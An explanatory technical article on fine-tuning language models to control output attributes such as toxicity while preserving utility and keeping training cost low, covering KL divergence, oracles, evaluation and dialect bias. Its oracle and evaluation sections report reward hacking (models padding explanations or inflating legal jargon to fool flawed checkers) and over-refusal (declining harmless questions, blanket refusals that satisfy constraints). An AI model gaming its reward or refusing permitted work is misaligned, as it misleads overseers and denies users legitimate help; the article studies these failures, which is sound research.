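# Attribute control, utility preservation and training cost in fine-tuning large language models

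## What the three goals are

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it on a vast amount of text, mostly from the web (pretraining), and then usually train it further on a smaller, chosen body of material (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning can teach a model about a firm's products or house style. It can also make the model's outputs show or avoid some property, which researchers call an attribute, such as a cheerful tone, abusive language, or refusal to help with a crime.

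Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, describe three goals that a developer wants to meet together when fine-tuning a model to control an attribute of its outputs. The outputs should satisfy the attribute, the model should stay as useful as it was, and the training should require about the same resources as fine-tuning without any control.

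A company might fine-tune a chat model on its manuals, staff notes, and several years of support conversations, some of them with furious customers. It wants the model to know its products, never turn abusive, and still write code and French as well as before. It has the budget for one ordinary fine-tuning run.

### Probabilities, and what fine-tuning changes

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and whatever text has followed it so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

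P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a reply is found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so a three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. Abusiveness is a property of the whole reply, but the model predicts one token at a time. For example, "You are a" can end in "star" or in an insult.

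Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine these probabilities. The same weights affect both how the model replies to an angry customer and how well it handles French grammar, so training on one set of texts also shifts the probabilities on prompts outside that set.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of each successive token in a fixed set of example outputs. The model generates nothing during training. It learns to imitate, as Lambert (2026) puts it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

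Reinforcement learning trains a model on outputs it generates itself. A scoring function gives each output a numerical reward, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) based the reward on people's preferences to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. They ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on human rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 more.

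LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while its correction might be the product of two thin matrices that have 65,536 numbers in total. LoRA determines only which numbers training changes, so developers can combine it with SFT or reinforcement learning.

Activation steering does not change the model's weights. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers record the model's internal activations on examples of opposite behaviours, extract a vector that separates the two, and add a multiple of that vector to the hidden layers while the model generates text. The multiplier sets the strength of the steering.

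### How far has the model moved?

Most of the methods need some measure of the distance between the model before and after training. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) × ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical.

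Suppose that, faced with a furious customer, the company's base model (the model before tuning) replies abusively 10% of the time, and that the tuned model does so 1% of the time. With all replies lumped into "polite" and "abusive", the two orders give:

- KL(tuned ‖ base) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10) ≈ 0.071 nats
- KL(base ‖ tuned) = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ 0.144 nats

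The second figure is twice the first, although both describe the same change in the model. Each figure is an average weighted by the distribution written first, so the tenfold drop in abusive replies has a weight of 0.01 in the first figure and 0.10 in the second. If tuning removed abuse completely, the first figure would rise to only 0.105 nats, while the second would be infinite.

The order matters in practice because training methods differ in which one they use. Reinforcement learning usually includes a KL penalty with the tuned model first. As Lambert explains, this penalty is large when the tuned model gives high probability to outputs that the original model considered very unlikely. SFT amounts to minimising a KL divergence with the training data's distribution first, which penalises the model for giving low probability to anything in the data, including the angry exchanges in the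 company's case.

### The oracle and the pass rate

To train against abuse, the company needs a way to recognise it. Meng and colleagues use a function C(x, y), which they call the oracle, that takes a prompt and an output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The oracle can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier, or a mixture. Their method treats it as a black box and uses only the 0 or 1 it returns.

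A poor oracle may rely on superficial cues, and Meng and colleagues warn that the tuned model can learn the same shortcuts. For example, an oracle that penalises the word "kill" would give a low score to a correct answer about stopping a Linux process. Lambert gives examples of two chat models from 2023 refusing such questions, though he attributes the refusals to data guidelines and deployment settings as well as to training.

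With the oracle in place, the three goals read as follows:

1. Attribute control: the model's outputs pass the oracle with high probability.
2. Utility preservation: the model performs comparably to the original model on benchmarks of usefulness.
3. Training efficiency: fine-tuning with control costs about the same as typical fine-tuning.

Only the first comes with a formula. For every prompt x, with outputs y drawn from the tuned model,

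E[ C(x, y) ] ≥ δ

Since C is either 0 or 1, the expectation on the left is the probability that an output is acceptable. The user picks δ. If δ is 0.99, the model may produce an unacceptable output with probability at most 1% for any prompt, and if δ is 1, it may never produce one.

The constraint is demanding because it must hold for every prompt. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 prompts never produce abuse, but one, such as a message from an abusive customer, produces it half the time. The average pass rate is 99.95%, yet the model violates the constraint at δ = 0.99, and at any other δ above one half.

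A model that answers every prompt with the same polite refusal would also trivially satisfy the formula. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who writes that someone's child is stupid, to which a bare "I can't answer" would be harmless but unhelpful. The survey therefore pairs control with text quality, which it defines as fluency, helpfulness and diversity. The second goal, utility preservation, is broader, because a model can write fluent, friendly prose and still have lost its ability to do arithmetic. It is also measured against the original model, so a decline in the French of the company's model counts as a loss of utility whether the politeness training or the product manuals caused it.

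"Comparable" and "similar" have no set thresholds, so a developer has a lot of room to declare success. The cost goal affects whether anyone uses a method at all. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on adding synthetic safety-related text to pretraining data, argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are simple to implement and do little harm to general ability.

### Three easy answers

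An obvious first step is to run the oracle over the training data and remove whatever fails. This takes little compute and preserves most of the model's abilities, but it gives only weak control. The filtered data contains ordinary exchanges, so the model gets no practice at staying civil when a prompt is abusive. When Meng and colleagues tried it on Llama-7B, 21.9% of the model's outputs on a toxicity test were still toxic, compared with 23.0% before any tuning. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reports that tuning a safety-trained model on entirely benign tasks, such as mathematics tutoring, can weaken its safety behaviour even when the developer has no ill intent. Even with perfect filtering, the company could therefore end up with a ruder model than the one it started with.

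So the company might write a few thousand courteous model replies to rude customers and run SFT on those alone. This gives the model the practice it lacked, but nothing in the training objective rewards it for keeping its ability to write code or French, so those abilities can degrade as the weights change. Meng and colleagues expect training on a small toxicity corpus alone to cause serious loss of earlier abilities, so they mix in general text. The loss can also be greater for some kinds of text than for others. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work by Xu and colleagues (2021) in which making models less toxic also made them worse at modelling text from under-represented groups, because of prejudicial correlations in the training data.

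Reinforcement learning optimizes for the attribute directly. The company would let the model reply to hostile prompts, use the oracle's verdict as the reward, and add a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. This controls the attribute but raises training cost, the third goal. Every update needs freshly generated outputs and a score for each, and the penalty needs the original model's probabilities for the same text. Meng and colleagues also object that preference data is expensive to generate, though this objection is weaker where a classifier can serve as the reward, as it did in their comparison.

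Lambert calls reinforcement learning from human feedback far more costly than plain instruction tuning, and he quotes accounts of training Olmo 3, an openly documented 32-billion-parameter model, that illustrate the scale. One SFT run used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. An extended reinforcement-learning run used 224 GPUs for 21 days, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly twelve times as much. That run taught long chains of reasoning, so a company that only wants short, civil replies can expect reinforcement learning to need more compute than SFT, but by a much smaller margin.

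### A practical tension, not an impossibility

These are shortcomings of known methods. No theorem forbids meeting all three goals.

The first two goals, attribute control and utility preservation, are compatible in principle. The base model is abusive to furious customers 10% of the time. Removing the abusive replies from its distribution and scaling up the remaining 90% proportionally gives a distribution that always passes the oracle. The acceptable replies keep their relative probabilities, and prompts that never drew abuse are unaffected. The KL divergence KL(new‖base) is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, the same as before, and no fully compliant distribution has a lower one. Meng and colleagues train toward a distribution of this kind. It is hard to find weights that reproduce it on every prompt in one affordable training run.

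Some published theorems suggest the opposite. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) asserts that in highly capable models, the training directions that improve capability and safety generally oppose each other. According to its proof sketch, capability comes from smoothing over broad patterns, while safety depends on sharp exceptions. This may well describe a tendency, but the theorem does not claim that the conflict always occurs, and the argument does not quantify the loss. A companion theorem gives training no chance of finding a safe model if safe models form an infinitely thin slice of all possible models. That theorem does not apply to a pass rate of at least 0.99, because the models that meet this threshold form a region with some thickness.

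Wolf and colleagues prove, for steering only, that adding a long enough vector must damage the model's answers. Their proof rests on several assumptions, one of which is that the vector acts like random noise on unrelated questions. Under the same assumptions, when the vector is short, the gain in the desired behaviour grows in proportion to its length while the damage grows with the square of its length, so a little steering produces more gain than damage.

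Experiments do not suggest a fixed trade-off between attribute control and utility either. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates on pretraining text greatly reduced these losses without making human raters like the model less. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested models with and without a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. In evaluations of code-tuned models, the prompt made the smaller models markedly worse but improved those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On a separate word-prediction test, it slightly reduced performance at every size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, sensibly concludes that researchers should measure safety and utility together and should not assume that improving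 one reduces the other.

### "Alignment tax" and "forgetting"

One term for lost utility, "alignment tax" or "safety tax", comes from discussions of AI safety. The entry *Alignment Tax* on LessWrong, a forum where much of that discussion takes place, defines it as the extra cost of building an aligned system compared with an unaligned one, including developer time and computation as well as lost performance. This broad definition covers both the second and third goals. Ouyang and colleagues used the term more narrowly, for lower scores on particular tasks, and that use is now common among people who train models. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the score on a general evaluation before safety training minus the score after it.

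"Forgetting", often called "catastrophic forgetting", is a term from research on continual learning, in which one network learns several tasks in sequence and gets worse at the early ones as it learns the later ones. The definition does not involve safety. Recent papers connect forgetting with the "alignment tax". *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the tax as forgetting of general knowledge, reasoning, code and mathematics during preference training.

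Forgetting and an alignment tax can still occur separately. If training on the product manuals makes the company's model lose its French, the model has forgotten something, but this isn't an alignment tax because the training wasn't for alignment. If safety training leaves a model's knowledge of chemistry intact but makes it decline harmless chemistry questions, the drop in its score counts as an alignment tax, although the model has forgotten nothing.

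## How control, utility and cost are measured

The company has to quantify each of the three goals to find out whether its tuned model meets them. Control seems the easiest to measure because the oracle already evaluates every output.

### Classifiers, people and model judges

Much of the research on toxicity has used Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores short texts from 0 to 1. The score reflects how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe it is, so a text at 0.7 is not necessarily nastier than one at 0.5. Researchers use different thresholds to turn the score into a pass or a fail. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark built from sentence openings found on the web, uses 0.5, while Meng and colleagues used 0.1 when they labelled outputs for one of their comparison methods.

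RealToxicityPrompts also samples 25 outputs for each prompt and reports how often at least one is toxic. If each output independently has a 2% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. A toxicity rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of outputs sampled per prompt.

Human ratings are closer to what the company cares about, but they are slow to collect and raters disagree. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared human ratings with Perspective scores. The researchers made a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic by filtering its pretraining data, discarding toxic outputs, and steering its activations, then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. The raters' agreement was only fair, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

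On average, human toxicity ratings fell along with the classifier's, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be not toxic. In one model, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

The models in that study are now old, but the arithmetic behind the result still applies. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of abusive replies and 1% of polite ones. When 10% of replies are abusive, about 91% of its flags are correct. When training has cut abusive replies to 0.1%, only about 8% of its flags are correct. The flag rate then mostly measures the classifier's mistakes, and lowering it further may not benefit customers.

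Classifiers also change. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, which Jigsaw retrained without publishing a changelog. It cites an experiment in which rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on 31 December 2026, after which nobody can rerun the old measurements.

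The third option is to have a large language model grade texts against a written rubric. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, used a 32-billion-parameter judge and checked it by rating samples themselves, without knowing which method had produced each text. They report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. Kappa was 0.856 for toxicity, 0.620 for fluency and 0.456 for following instructions. A much smaller toxicity classifier ranked the models and methods almost exactly as the judge did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This suggests that the classifier could be a cheaper way to rank methods on toxicity, although none of the methods in the study had been trained against either grader.

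### Training against a flawed oracle

Suppose the company's oracle misses sarcasm. Of the base model's replies to furious customers, 9% are open insults and 1% are sarcastic abuse. If we remove every reply that fails the oracle and scale up the rest to total 100%, sarcastic abuse makes up 1/91 of the replies, or 1.1%. The measured pass rate is then 100%, although only 98.9% of replies are free of abuse.

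This damage is mild because the rescaling keeps the relative probabilities of the replies that pass. Training to maximise a graded score changes those relative probabilities. If sarcastic replies score even slightly higher than plain courteous ones, each update moves more probability towards them, until a penalty or the end of training stops this. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

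How far a model exploits a flawed checker is usually hard to measure, because the true score is unknown. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where software can compute it. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request, citing the features of the request that mattered. One flawed checker gave credit when the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 steps of training on this checker, its score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to add irrelevant features, and one explanation from late in training cited eight when three settled the decision. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871 on average.

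Not every flawed checker had this effect. Checkers that still ranked better explanations above worse ones did no harm. A checker that looked only at the final decision soon gave every output the maximum score, so the model had nothing left to learn from. The padding checker did damage in all ten replication runs, but the amount varied for unexplained reasons.

Similar patterns appear in less artificial tasks. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training score and a more trusted score rose together until about step 240, when the trusted score peaked at 31.2%. The trusted score then declined while the training score kept rising to 72%. A legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 held-out examples as its answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon.

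Testing the oracle on labelled examples before training is a limited safeguard, because training moves the model towards outputs that the labelled set may barely cover. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses simulated scoring errors and finds that a score that is inaccurate for the best outputs can look acceptable while the KL divergence is small, then fail badly as it grows. A score that ranks only the top 10% of outputs correctly does almost as well as a perfect one at moderate divergence. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes judges that reason before scoring. They beat simpler judges on validation tests, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when the judges supplied the training reward.

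It is better to grade the finished model with something that played no part in training. Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with one classifier and scored the results with another. Meng and colleagues used the same ToxiGen classifier for both in their main comparison, so the fall they report, from 23.0% to 14.2%, is strictly a fall in what that classifier flags. Some of it is probably a real reduction in toxicity, but their toxicity scores alone cannot show how much.

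### What each test of utility misses

Knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on dozens of subjects, are the most common check on utility. The usual scoring software takes whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability. If tuning lowers the probability of the right letter from 0.70 to 0.40, and each of the others now has 0.20, the question is still scored as correct.

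Errors do more damage in free writing than in multiple-choice tests because every token builds on the ones before it. Suppose tuning raises the chance of a derailing token from 0.01% to 1%. The probability that a 200-token reply contains none falls from 98% to 13%, but a test that scores a single letter could easily miss the change. Macocco and colleagues object to MMLU as a check on controlled models for this reason, though they argue from the test's format and did not measure a gap between MMLU scores and the quality of free writing. In their experiments, steering towards the topic of carrots made one model write "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over.

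Fluency ratings would catch the carrots, but they can miss a loss of task accuracy. When Welbl and colleagues filtered the pretraining data most strictly, human ratings of grammar, comprehensibility and consistency changed by at most 4%, but accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, dropped from 50.1% to 34.9%. The filter removed 78% of the documents, which is harsher than most fine-tuning. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is a cheaper substitute for fluency ratings, but Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between it and judged fluency.

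Neither kind of test would catch a model that gracefully refuses a reasonable request. Catching this requires a test of instruction following, which is where graders are weakest. The judge in the study by Macocco and colleagues gave top marks to 72% of outputs, which leaves little room to show an improvement or a loss. Much of its disagreement with people came from replies that only elaborated on the wording of the request. For example, when asked to explain a belief, a model defined the word "belief", and the judge counted this as full compliance.

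### Losses that an average hides

A model can also keep its average score on all of these tests while getting much worse for some users. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium and measured perplexity on harmless tweets. One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations during generation. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

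Another method, GeDi, uses a smaller model to reweight the main model's token probabilities, and has a setting for control strength. With the setting at zero, perplexity on African American English was about three times that on white-aligned English. At the strongest setting tested, the ratio was almost 400. Crowdworkers also preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in African American English.

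Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments target minorities, so words for those groups become associated with toxicity. A method trained on such labels steers the model away from the dialect and the identity words as well as the abuse.

An ordinary test set would barely reveal that a model had become much worse at predicting African American English, which made up 0.07% of the documents in the web corpus that Welbl and colleagues used. If the loss on those documents rose by one nat per token, the average over the corpus would rise by about 0.0007, from roughly 2.4.

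Separate figures for each group are therefore necessary, but they can still mislead. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter with an acceptance rate of at least ε cannot raise the loss on an n-token text by more than −ln(ε)/n per token. For ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the limit is 0.023 nats per token, however prejudiced the filter is. A small gap in loss between groups therefore does little to rule out harm, although a large gap is evidence of it.

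*Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models predict human preferences less well for texts in African American Language and discourage replies in that dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts the average drop in accuracy at 4%. This matters for control because the oracle is often a reward model. Safety training, however, does not seem to have caused the dialect disparity in Llama 3.1 8B. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the standard model with an uncensored version. Without the safety measures, accuracy on African American English prompts was 1% lower, and the gap in how simply the model wrote for the two dialects widened.

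Results also depend on how the test text is produced. In an experiment in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), inserting dialect features by rule lowered reasoning scores considerably less than having people rewrite the same questions in the dialect. Automatically generated tests may therefore underestimate how much dialect lowers a model's scores.

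### Counting the cost

Computation is the easiest cost to estimate. A model with N parameters is usually estimated to need about 2N arithmetic operations per generated token and 6N per training token. Passing a token forward through the network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Both estimates leave out the attention calculations, which grow with the length of the text.

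SFT on one output of T tokens per prompt then costs 6NT. A method that samples k outputs of the same length and trains on all of them pays 2NkT for generation and 6NkT for training, so relative to SFT it costs

(2 + 6)k / 6

With k = 32, the number of samples per prompt in Meng and colleagues' reinforcement-learning baseline, this comes to about 43.

Most of that factor comes from using 32 outputs per prompt. SFT on 32 ready-written outputs would take 32 times as much compute as SFT on one, and sampling the outputs from the model adds only a third to that. The formula also ignores prompt tokens. If prompts are much longer than replies and the trainer reprocesses the prompt with each sample, the ratio drops towards 32. Adding a KL penalty to the original formula raises the ratio to about 53, because the base model also has to process every sampled token, which adds another 2N per token.

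Computation is only one item on the bill:

- **Memory.** Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and the optimiser's running averages, or 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, before activations. LoRA avoids much of this. A frozen copy of the base model for a KL penalty adds about 14 GB.
- **Labels and oracle calls.** Sampling 32 outputs for each of 50,000 prompts means 1.6 million verdicts. At 100 milliseconds each, the response time that Hartmann and colleagues give for Perspective, that is 44 hours if the calls run one after another. Human labels cost far more.
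- **Auxiliary models.** Some methods train a second network to guide the first. It needs its own data, memory and training time.
- **Hyperparameter runs.** A method that needs ten trial runs to find a good control strength costs ten times its advertised price.
- **Elapsed time.** Generation is slow for the number of operations involved, since each token has to wait for the one before. Work done in parallel finishes sooner but is no smaller. Meng and colleagues made their method three times faster by running its three stages at once, which saves time without saving much computation.
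- **Added inference cost.** Methods that act during generation are cheap to set up, but they charge for every reply.

The compute used at inference can decide which method takes less compute overall. Suppose a company has a 7-billion-parameter model and 50,000 prompts with 32-token replies. Training on 32 samples per prompt takes 2.8 × 10¹⁸ more operations than SFT. Alternatively, the company could leave the model as it is, generate four replies to every customer message and send the least toxic. That adds 6N operations per delivered token, where N is the number of parameters, or 42 billion here. The extra operations for the two methods are equal after about 67 million delivered tokens, or some 220,000 replies of 300 tokens each. Training takes less compute only if the company sends more replies than that, which a busy support desk would soon do but a small firm might never do.

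### Comparing methods fairly

Nearly every method has a control strength, such as the weight on a penalty or the length of a steering vector. Turning it up usually buys control and costs utility, so one result per method says as much about the chosen setting as about the method. In this invented example the base model's utility score is 70:

| Control strength | A: pass rate | A: utility | B: pass rate | B: utility |
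|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 90% | 69 | 90% | 66 |
| Medium | 95% | 66 | 95% | 65 |
| Strong | 99% | 57 | 99% | 63 |

If a paper reported only the light settings, A would appear better by three points, but if it reported only the strong settings, B would appear better by six. The company's choice depends on its δ, and at 0.99 it should choose B. Comparing A's light setting with B's strong one would not show which method is better, since each wins on one goal.

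The remedy is to run every method at several strengths and plot control against utility. The Pareto frontier consists of the results that no other result beats on one goal without doing worse on another. Here, those are A's light and medium settings and B's strong setting. Two methods can then be compared by their utility at the same control pass rate, preferably measured by a grader that neither method trained against.

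A separate comparison gives both methods equal computation. If B used four times as much as A, A should get the same amount, which could go toward more data or a finer search for the right strength. Meng and colleagues did this only in part. They varied their own method's penalty weight to draw a curve of toxicity against commonsense reasoning, but their table gives only one setting for each of the other methods they compared with it. Varying the reward in the reinforcement-learning baseline might have moved its results closer to the curve, or past it.

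*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a toy model small enough to calculate exactly to show that optimising a flawed score can raise the true reward and then lower it. A flexible method raised the true reward from 0.309 to a peak of about 0.666, but further optimisation lowered it to 0.398. A more restricted method ended at 0.603, below the flexible method's peak but well above its final value. Restriction did not protect the true reward when the score instead overrated an already common output, and the restricted method fell to 0.042.

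Small differences also need repeated runs to confirm them. Arunkumar and colleagues trained on the exact score with two random seeds and got 0.838 and 0.905. That gap is about as large as the fall in the true score during training on the padding checker, from 0.731 to 0.667. On MMLU, Meng and colleagues' method scored 33.9 and reinforcement learning scored 33.6. With about 14,000 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, so the 0.3-point difference is no reason to prefer either method. Few papers provide the figures needed for such a check. One review cited in *EvalSafetyGap* found that 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

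## Why stronger control tends to cost utility

Raising the control strength usually lowers utility. Some of that loss may be unavoidable for any method that meets the constraint, and some may come from the method used. Working out the smallest change to the model that would meet the constraint helps separate the two.

### The smallest change that meets the constraint

For a single prompt, let p be the base model's distribution over outputs, s its pass rate, and q any distribution under which every output passes. As in the earlier example of the furious customers, removing the failing outputs and dividing the probability of each passing output by s gives p*, the q closest to p as measured by KL(q ‖ p).

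The proof is short. For every passing output y, p(y) = s × p*(y). Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) × ln( q(y) / (s × p*(y)) ) = KL(q ‖ p*) − ln s

The term −ln s is the same whichever compliant q the company picks. The other term, KL(q ‖ p*), is never negative and is zero only when q is p*. The minimum total is therefore −ln s, and any other distribution that always passes has a total that is higher by KL(q ‖ p*). *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) generalizes this result to several constraints at once.

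If the company settles for a pass rate of δ below 1, some failing outputs can stay. The cheapest q then multiplies every passing output by δ/s and every failing output by (1 − δ)/(1 − s), which leaves the relative probabilities within each group alone. Its cost is

δ ln(δ/s) + (1 − δ) ln( (1 − δ)/(1 − s) )

If s is already at least δ, the best change is no change, and the cost is zero.

In the experiments by Meng and colleagues, 23.0% of Llama-7B's outputs were toxic before tuning, so 0.77 is a realistic value for s. Assume for now that every prompt has this pass rate:

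| Target pass rate δ | Minimum cost in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.003 |
| 0.90 | 0.057 |
| 0.95 | 0.123 |
| 0.99 | 0.217 |
| 1.00 | 0.261 |

The first 13 percentage points of improvement took 0.057 nats, and the last ten took another 0.204, more than three times as much. As the success rate nears 100%, each further point removes a larger share of the remaining failures: a tenth when the failure rate falls from 10% to 9%, but half when it falls from 2% to 1%.

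As the control target δ increases, the cost rises at a rate equal to the log-odds of δ minus the log-odds of s, where the log-odds of a probability x is ln(x/(1 − x)). This rate is 0.99 at a target of 0.90 and 3.39 at a target of 0.99.

Real prompts differ in how often their outputs pass, which increases the average change needed to make every output pass. If half of the prompts pass 99% of the time and the other half 55%, the average pass rate is still 0.77, but the change required is 0.304 nats on average instead of 0.261. A prompt that almost never draws an acceptable reply requires a very large change, because −ln s grows without limit as the pass rate s approaches zero.

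### Graded attributes

Tone and sentiment come in degrees, so a yes or no from an oracle may be too coarse. Suppose a scorer gives each output a reward r(y), and the company wants a high average reward without moving far from the base model. It can look for the q that maximises

E[ r(y) ] − β × KL(q ‖ p)

where β sets the price of each nat. Lambert works through the algebra, and the answer is

q(y) = p(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

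with Z chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The argument has the same shape as before. Rewriting the objective in terms of this distribution leaves a constant, β ln Z, minus β times the KL divergence from q to it, and that is largest when the divergence is zero.

This operation is called exponential tilting. Khalifa and colleagues reach the same form by fixing the average score in advance instead of setting a penalty. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models to match features of whole outputs, uses exponential tilting to interpret its method.

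Suppose the base model's replies are warm 20% of the time, neutral 70% and cold 10%, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. At β = 0.5, the tilted model is warm 42% of the time, neutral 55% and cold 3%, and its KL divergence from the base model is 0.15 nats. At β = 0.1, it is warm 98% of the time, and neutral replies almost disappear even though they were acceptable. The divergence is then about ten times as large, at 1.47 nats.

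With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, tilting gives the same distributions as the pass-rate formula. Tilting multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). Raising the pass rate from 0.77 to 0.90 requires a β of about 1.0, raising it to 0.99 requires about 0.3, and no β above zero raises it to 1.00.

### Why the minimum can be harmless

KL divergence measures how much probability has moved, but not whether the outputs that lost probability were worth keeping. Removing the toxic 23% of outputs produces a divergence of 0.261 nats, and so would removing any other 23%, including the most helpful ones.

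If the failing outputs are worthless, the smallest change that removes them loses nothing the company wants. *disco* (2023), a paper on a software toolkit for this kind of control, goes further and describes the closest compliant distribution as one that avoids catastrophic forgetting. That is a reasonable description of the target distribution, but the trained model may not match it closely.

### Training misses the minimum

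The target is a distribution over whole replies, but a language model generates tokens one at a time. Suppose half of a model's replies open with "You are" and the other half with "Thank you". Replies that open with "You are" contain an insult 90% of the time, and those that open with "Thank you" do so 10% of the time. Half of all replies are therefore free of insults, so a distribution with no insults must have a KL divergence of at least 0.69 nats from the original. In the closest such distribution, 90% of replies open with "Thank you".

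A simple filter might block the insult only when it is about to appear. Every reply would pass, but half would still open with "You are" and then have to continue differently. This comes to 1.20 nats, which is above the minimum. To reach the minimum, the model has to avoid "You are" before it has written anything offensive, so it needs an estimate of how each opening will turn out. Meng and colleagues train a second network to make that estimate token by token.

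Sometimes no practical model can match the target exactly. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, assuming the standard conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. They construct a model that writes a hard puzzle and then a proposed solution, which an oracle checks. The closest compliant distribution contains only solvable puzzles with correct solutions. To produce it token by token, a model would have to determine quickly whether a puzzle had a solution before writing that solution.

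This worst case does not stop a company from coming very close to a 99% pass rate on abuse. Kim and colleagues point out a more mundane limit that applies to every fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning alone cannot completely remove any output that the base model could produce, because the function that turns a network's scores into token probabilities never returns exactly zero.

Experiments by Kim and colleagues show how far training can fall short. The target was 30-token texts containing the word "amazing", which Gemma-2B, a small Google model, produces only about once in 435 attempts. A model that always includes the word must therefore have a KL divergence of at least about 6.1 nats from the original. SFT on the passing samples moved the model towards the target and then stalled. A method that kept drawing new samples from the model during training and reinforced the passing ones got closer.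 It worked best when it started from a prompt that asked for the word, but the resulting model still passed only 41.6% of the time. To make every output pass, the researchers discarded failures and sampled again.

Asking for the word "amazing" in the prompt, with no training, also gave a high pass rate, but the texts were very different from the target distribution. Kim and colleagues discarded every text that lacked the word, then compared how much the texts in each set repeated one another's five-word sequences. The repetition score was 0.032 for the target, 0.040 for the trained model and 0.156 for the prompted model. The prompted model also tended to put "amazing" near the start. Since all the remaining texts contained the word, the prompted model's lower variety is a loss of utility at equal control.

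Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 17 constraints, including single words, topics and sentiment. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only meeting the constraint soon reached a very high pass rate, but it produced repetitive text. When the target was very positive text, its outputs included "High quality performance high quality performance product". Adding a KL penalty helped, but one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism still made up 4,418 of 10,000 samples. Their method, which trains towards the distribution closest to the original model that meets the constraint, kept more variety but did not reach a full pass rate.

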